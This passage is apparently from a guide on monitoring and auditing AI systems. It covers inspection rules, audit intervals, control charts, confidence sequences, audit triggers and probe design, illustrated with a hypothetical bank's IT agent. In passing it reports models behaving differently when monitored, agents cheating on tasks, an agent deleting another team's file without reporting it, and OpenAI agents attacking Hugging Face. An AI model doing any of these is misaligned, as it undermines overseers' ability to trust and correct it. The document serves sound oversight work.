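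Both companies' stages set conditions for moving forward, but neither published schedule has a rule like the one in ISO 2859-1 that brings back stricter checks after poor results. The state can modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks, but officials would have to decide to do so, and without pass marks they would have to argue about what counts as a miss. A better schedule would also set conditions for moving back, for example by requiring prior approval again after one serious adverse event.

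Companies should not be able to change their limits on their own. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), any change to Nolla's safety protocol needs written approval signed by all parties. At the bank, the team that runs the IT agent could tighten the agent's limits at any time but would likewise need the risk department's signature to loosen them.

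### When a clean record misleads

The bank's switching rule responds to common failures but is unlikely to detect rare ones. Suppose one run a day gives an intruder access to customer data. A daily sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including that run, so there is an 82% chance that staff will miss all ten such runs in the ten days the agent takes to qualify for reduced inspection. By the rule of three, even if all 2,000 sampled runs are clean, there could still be up to about 15 harmful runs a day.

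The bank should therefore treat severe failures separately from the ordinary count. It should bring back approvals as soon as staff learn of a single severe failure, whether from the sample or from a complaint. No realistic number of clean runs would justify looser limits on actions that could cause a ruinous loss, so the approval requirement and the call rate for those actions should stay fixed.

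A record also covers only the kinds of work that produced it. If the agent handles thousands of password resets a day but restarts only five live servers, a daily random sample of 200 runs will include a restart about once every ten days. Excellent results would then come almost entirely from password resets. The bank should keep a separate record for each type of action and review every restart until it has seen enough to judge.

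An update to the model can make the whole record out of date. ISO 2859-1 is meant mainly for a continuing series of batches, and on day 16 the series in the bank's example came to an end. The agent that staff checked on day 17 was in effect a new supplier, yet it inherited the old one's reduced inspection. The simplest remedy is to return to normal inspection and set the score to zero after every change to the model, instructions or tools. (Some changes also call for a full audit.)

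Reduced inspection saves the bank $240 a day at $2 a run, but each reset interrupts those savings. If the provider updates the model once a month (every 21 working days), the agent can spend at most 11 of those days on reduced inspection, which saves about $2,600. If the provider updates it every two weeks, the agent will never qualify. The bank could instead try each new version on 1,000 runs a day while the old version handles the rest, and keep a separate record for each. IMDA also recommends rolling agents out gradually. Running both versions only works if the provider announces its updates and keeps the old version available.

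Looser review also produces less evidence, just when the bank is relying on the agent more. If the failure rate jumps to 2%, normal inspection has a 76% chance of rejecting the first day's runs, but reduced inspection has only a 48% chance. On average the bank would notice about a day later, after roughly 160 more failed runs. That delay may be acceptable in exchange for reading 120 fewer runs every day. But if the bank kept cutting the sample as clean days added up, until it reached ten runs a day, staff would see a failure only about once every five days at a 2% failure rate.

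The sample therefore needs a minimum size, however good the system's record is. The bank can base this minimum on how many bad days it could tolerate before noticing a problem. It should draw the minimum sample at random from all runs, including those that the fixed rules and the model judge have cleared.

People can also distort the record. If one more failure will return an agent to normal inspection, the team that relies on the agent has a reason to call that failure a misunderstanding. Someone outside the team should grade the runs, preferably without knowing the agent's current score.

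AISI found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, so the agent's behaviour might change too. A good record under required approvals may not carry over to work without them. When the bank lets its agent restart live servers alone, it should for a while read more of those runs afterwards than it did before. In Utah's second stage, physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance but still review every one. The bank could likewise review all of the agent's first 100 unsupervised restarts before it starts to sample.

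## When should a full audit be repeated?

The bank should repeat a full audit whenever a change casts doubt on the last one's findings. It also needs a maximum interval between audits, in case nobody notices such a change. Between audits, software can check the system constantly, a practice some call continuous assurance. For example, a program could compare every permission the IT agent grants an employee with the list allowed for that employee's role.

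| Approach | What starts a check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Calendar audit** | A date | Faults wait for the next date |
| **Event-triggered audit** | A change or an incident | A change that nobody notices starts nothing |
| **Continuous assurance** | Nothing, because the checks never stop | Covers only what a computer can test |

### How long a fault waits for a scheduled audit

Suppose the bank audits a system every *T* months and a fault appears at a random moment. The next audit is *T*/2 months away on average. If each audit finds the fault with probability *d*, the bank needs 1/*d* audits on average, so the fault survives for another 1/*d* − 1 intervals after that first audit:

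average time to discovery = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

If an annual audit finds every fault, a fault goes undetected for six months on average. If it finds only half of them, the average is 18 months, during which the IT agent would complete about 5.5 million runs.

Improving audits helps more than running them more often. Starting from an annual audit with a detection probability *d* of 0.5, adding a second audit each year cuts the average delay to nine months, while raising *d* to 1 cuts it to six. In practice *d* can be low, as when New York City's reviewers missed most of the potential problems in its hiring-tool audits.

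The formula assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding a fault that earlier audits missed. But if the auditors never look at folder permissions, they will miss a permissions fault every year. The bank should therefore vary the audit methods and occasionally change the auditors.

The same formula helps to set the interval. Suppose an audit costs *C*, serious faults appear *r* times a year, and each costs *L* per year until somebody finds it. With *T* in years, the yearly cost of audits and undiscovered faults is *C*/*T* + *rLT*(1/*d* − 1/2), which is lowest when:

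*T* = √(*C* / (*rL*(1/*d* − 1/2)))

If an audit costs $50,000, a fault appears every two years, and each fault costs $200,000 a year until it is found, the best interval between audits is one year, provided each audit finds every fault. If each audit finds half of the faults, the best interval is about seven months.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

Models now change much faster than that. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, lists five models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. If the bank's supplier updates its model monthly, an annual audit examines one version in 12. The same problem limits the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028, though less when they examine a company's procedures than when they examine a particular model.

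Some faults also appear and disappear between audits. The bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning lasted 15 days, so an annual audit on a random date would have had a 4% chance of falling within that period.

Auditing every version in full is not realistic either, since a six-week audit of a model that changes monthly would finish after the next version was already in use. In workshops described by Rao and colleagues, participants had trouble keeping up with vendors' releases and wanted to be sure they could monitor new features before switching them on. The bank can keep up by having software rerun the tests of the model's answers for each version, while people examine slower-changing matters, such as who approves risky actions, less often.

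### The false alarms that come from testing every week

Frequent testing creates the opposite problem of too many false alarms, as with daily tests of the chatbot's answers. If the bank runs 52 independent weekly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and nothing changes all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If every alarm led to a full audit, the bank would pay for two or three unnecessary audits a year on average.

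Suppose staff grade 1,400 random chatbot answers a week and normally find 14 wrong. An ordinary test at about the 5% level raises the alarm at 21 wrong answers. A stricter test, at about the 0.1% level, raises it at 28. The stricter test almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses a doubling of the error rate in about half of the weeks.

Control charts use several weeks' results together. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, traces this kind of monitoring to work on factory inspection published by E. S. Page in 1954, and recommends it for language models in use. In one common version, the cumulative sum chart, the analyst keeps a running total:

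new total = max(0, old total + this week's wrong answers − 20.2)

A reference value of 20.2 best separates the normal 14 wrong answers a week from a doubled 28. The chart adds each week's difference from 20.2 to a running total that cannot fall below zero, so the total stays at or near zero in ordinary weeks. If staff find 23, 22 and 26 wrong answers in successive weeks, it rises to 2.8, 4.6 and 10.4. With an alarm limit of 10, the chart raises the alarm in the third week, although no single week reached 28.

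| Weekly rule | False alarms if nothing changes | Average delay if errors rise by half | Average delay if errors double |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary test (21 or more)** | About 2.5 a year | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| **Strict test (28 or more)** | About one in 30 years | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |
| **Control chart (limit of 10)** | Fewer than one in 19 years | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |

The chart therefore adds about a week's delay for a large deterioration and six weeks for a moderate one. If a fault could cause a ruinous loss, the bank might prefer the ordinary test and accept its false alarms, as long as an alarm leads to a quick check before any audit.

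The calculation treats wrong answers as independent. Xie warns that failures can cluster, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later ones. The bank should set its limit using data from real past weeks, which include such clusters.

### Confidence sequences

A control chart detects a change but does not estimate the current failure rate. The bank can estimate that rate with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid however often anyone checks it. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate at one planned sample size. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance that at least one interval in the whole series misses a constant true rate is at most 5%.

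Many of these methods rest on Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends as a basis for continuous monitoring of risk models. The inequality can be pictured as an analyst who starts with $1 and keeps betting, at fair odds, that the system has changed. If the system has not changed, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check every day and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

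The price is a wider interval. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version for scores between 0 and 1, which divides the permitted error δ among all possible sample sizes. After *n* results, the interval extends this far on each side of the average:

*b* = √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2*n*)), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²*n*²)

With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 graded answers, the margin is 9.5 percentage points. The matching formula for a single look gives 4.3 points. To reach 4.3 points with constant looking, the bank would need about 5,800 answers, nearly six times as many. (Both margins are too wide for a failure rate of around 1%, because the formula ignores the fact that rare failures vary little.)

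More refined methods give narrower intervals. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) simulated 240 monthly checks on a loan model and compared several confidence sequences for how strongly the model's scores relate to what borrowers do. The best was 27% to 34% narrower than one that divided the error in a similar way to the simple formula, and it contained the true value at every check in at least 97% of the simulated histories.

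Checking results continuously can also save work, because the auditor can stop as soon as the answer is clear. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines a confidence sequence with results from earlier models, which help choose the questions for a new model. If an update has made the chatbot much worse, a few hundred answers may be enough to show it.

### Which events should trigger an audit

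Five kinds of event are good reasons to audit again:

| Trigger | Example at the bank | What to re-examine |
|---|---|---|
| **A new model version** | The supplier replaces the model behind the chatbot | Accuracy, refusals and the error rates of the model judge |
| **New tools or permissions** | The IT agent gains access to the payment system | Authority, approvals and the completeness of traces |
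| **New users** | The chatbot opens to business customers | Answers to the new group's questions |
| **Drift past a threshold** | Loan scores separate good and bad borrowers less well | The model's inputs and its link to repayment |
| **An incident** | The agent gives a stranger access to payroll | The control that failed, and others that rely on the same assumption |

A full audit after every small change would be too expensive, so the bank has to decide which changes require one. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. An instruction to write more briefly made Claude Code measurably worse, while a new server may make no difference to a chatbot's answers.

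It works better to ask whether the system can now cause a larger loss than before, and whether the change undermines evidence behind an earlier finding. If the possible loss has grown, as when the IT agent gains access to payments, the bank should audit before it switches on the new access, however good the agent's record. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) points out that evidence gathered under one kind of change does not establish that a system can handle another, and that evidence can go out of date when the data, the model or the conditions of use change.

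An audit report can make it easy to tell which findings still hold after a change by listing what each finding depends on. If the finding "the agent never resets administrators' passwords" depends on a block in the account system, it still holds after a new model version that leaves the block in place. If it depends on 500 test runs in which the model declined such requests, the new version voids it. The list should include parts that other companies control. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 audit requirements from the research literature, and the practitioners who assessed them identified one missing requirement, which concerned external components and suppliers.

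When the effect of a change is uncertain, the bank can compare the old and new versions on the same kind of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 87%, it needs about 1,400 separate tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same ones. It should compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one it audited. Ten updates that each lower the success rate by half a percentage point would look harmless individually, but together they would lower it by five points.

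Drift needs a similar distinction. Xu studied models that predict which borrowers will pay off their mortgages early, using 1.3 million loans from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac. The method compares a model's prediction with the outcome as follows:

actual log-odds = α + β × predicted log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If interest rates fall and everyone becomes more likely to repay early, α rises and the lender can recalibrate the model. If β falls, the scores are less closely linked to what borrowers do, and the model itself needs a review. Xu measures β from which loans ended early, taking the total number as given, so a rise in refinancing alone doesn't set off the alarm.

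In data from January 2016 to August 2025, the alarm for α sounded in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. A separate alarm for changes in β sounded for the unchanged model three months later, and for the retrained model in August 2019 because the link had become stronger. The β alarm averages at least 20 months between false alarms, which is a weaker guarantee than a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising one. An alarm should therefore prompt an investigation of its cause, and only some causes call for a full audit.

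Ranking accuracy (AUC) would have been a worse trigger. Xu calculated that if β had never changed, the retrained model's AUC would still have had 70% of its actual month-to-month variance in that later period and 78% in an earlier one, though the margins of error were wide. A bank that ordered an audit after every month with a low AUC would often be reacting to chance or to a different mix of borrowers.

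Full audits should be scheduled as well as triggered by known events, because a supplier may update a model without notice, or employees may start using the chatbot for tax advice without telling anyone. A maximum interval between audits limits how long such changes can go unaudited. The bank should install a security patch without waiting for an audit, and test the system straight afterwards.

### What an audit adds to logs

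An auditor judges whether the evidence from logs and tests is good enough. Suppose the bank's log shows no wrongly granted permissions for six months. An auditor would ask whether the log covers every server, whether the reviewers could have recognised a wrong permission, and whether anyone changed the definition of "wrong" during that time. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, for example, were not running on the exchanges they missed, so a log of alarms could not have revealed the gap.

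Owotogbe and colleagues add that an audit should state the scope and limits of its conclusion. In their survey of 128 practitioners, 81% of the ratings supported the proposed requirements, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow them find more faults.

Even a complete log has gaps for work the IT agent has not yet done, such as restarting a payment server.

### Testing situations that have not yet arisen

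Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, use "audit blind spots" to mean situations that a new agent will meet but that are missing from the available logs. An auditor wants to know how well the new agent will perform on average, but has only the logs of an older agent or of people doing the same job. The auditor can reweight those logs, giving more weight to situations the new agent will meet more often. Reweighting fails if a situation is missing from the logs, and collecting more logs from the old agent doesn't help because that agent never encounters it.

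Their method, called CAD, adds a small number of test runs, or probes, aimed at the gaps. It measures the mismatch between the evidence and the new agent's likely work:

mismatch = Σ (new agent's share)² / (share in the evidence)

The sum covers every combination of situation and action, and a perfect match gives 1. Suppose 20% of the new IT agent's work will be server restarts, but restarts make up 10 of 1,000 logged runs. The mismatch is 0.8²/0.99 + 0.2²/0.01, or about 4.6. If the bank adds 50 ordinary runs of the new agent, ten of them restarts, the mismatch falls to about 2.8. If the bank instead adds 50 probes that are all restarts, it falls to about 1.4.

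Real probes cannot start anywhere the auditor likes. To see how an agent handles a failed restart, the auditor must first bring it to the point of attempting one. CAD therefore works in rounds:

1. It estimates from the logs how the surroundings respond to each action.
2. It predicts which situations the new agent will meet.
3. It calculates the achievable set of probes that reduces the mismatch most.
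4. The auditor runs those probes, and the method repeats the calculation with the new data.

Li and colleagues tested the method in a small grid maze, a simulated moon landing, and a driving simulator with recordings of human drivers from the self-driving car company Waymo. After three rounds, the method combined logs and probes into one estimate of the new agent's average score. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true average. The rows use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

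| Test | Logs only | Logs and random probes | Logs and ordinary runs of the new agent | Logs and CAD's probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maze: 100 logs, 5 probes** | 8.81 | 8.49 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| **Moon landing: 1,000 logs, 50 probes** | 120.7 | 162.3 | 74.9 | 28.1 |
| **Driving: 1,000 logs, 50 probes** | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |

In the driving test, 50 chosen probes cut the error by 70% compared with logs alone, and by about half compared with running the new agent normally. Raising the number of logs from 1,000 to 2,000 barely reduced the error of the logs-only estimate, from about 3.8 to just under 3.8.

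CAD's advantage over ordinary runs shrank as the number of probes grew. With 200 probes and 1,000 driving logs, CAD's error was 1.39, compared with 1.44 for ordinary runs. With 100 probes and 500 logs, ordinary runs did slightly better. CAD is therefore most useful when only a few probes can be run.

None of the tests involved a language model. The method also requires the auditor to know the probability of each action the new agent might take, which a bank that rents its model may be unable to obtain. It estimates average performance, so the score could be accurate and still not reveal that an agent deletes a database once in 10,000 runs. Li and colleagues leave the design of probes for the worst outcomes to future work. The bank can still use the basic idea without the mathematics by listing what the new agent may do, counting how often each action appears in the logs, and testing the rarest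 and most dangerous ones first.

### What auditors can see, and who decides

An auditor's chance of finding a fault depends on how much access the auditor has. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, from white-box access to the model's internal values. With "outside-the-box" access, the auditor also sees code, documents, data and the results of internal tests. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. More access raises *d* in the delay formula, so the bank may gain more by opening its records to a yearly auditor than by hiring a black-box tester twice a year.

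An audit's independence depends on its scope and access to data as well as on who pays. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for its experiments. OpenAI set the range of dates, and the scope excluded the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back after they raised questions about the data, and again, after they pointed out gaps, to give them a fuller set of transcripts.

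Both sides handled this well, but the outcome depended on OpenAI's goodwill. A less cooperative company could have refused the second and third visits. Control over publication matters too. Anthropic, for example, had the right to veto METR's review of its risk report. The bank's contract with an auditor should therefore let the auditor choose which traces to examine, ask for more after seeing the first results, and report to the board without approval from the team that runs the system.

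### Repeated tests by outsiders

Participants in NIST's workshops observed that outside evaluations are often done only once, and asked how to build something lasting. Gray Swan's tracker is one attempt to do so. The company writes its own tests, runs new models on them as they come out, and publishes every result. In early December 2026, the tracker had 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 models.

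One set, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The bank's IT agent could easily make the same mistake.

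The results show why a finding about one model should not be applied to related models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, dated 12 November, cheated in 18.6% of runs, while Gemini 4 Neon, dated six days later, cheated in 8.0%.

Repeated tests lose their value if developers can train on them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company gave up a widely used public coding test because models had been trained on material from it and some of its tasks were faulty. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it less likely that models will be trained on them but harder for outsiders to spot faulty ones. The bank should keep some of its audit cases from its suppliers and replace a share of them for each audit.

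A public tracker such as Gray Swan's lets the bank compare models before it changes supplier, and a sharp rise in a new version's cheating rate would be a good reason to delay an update. But Gray Swan tests models in its own scenarios, without the bank's tools, permissions or fee table. The published rate would be the same for two banks renting the same model, even if only one had given it access to payroll.
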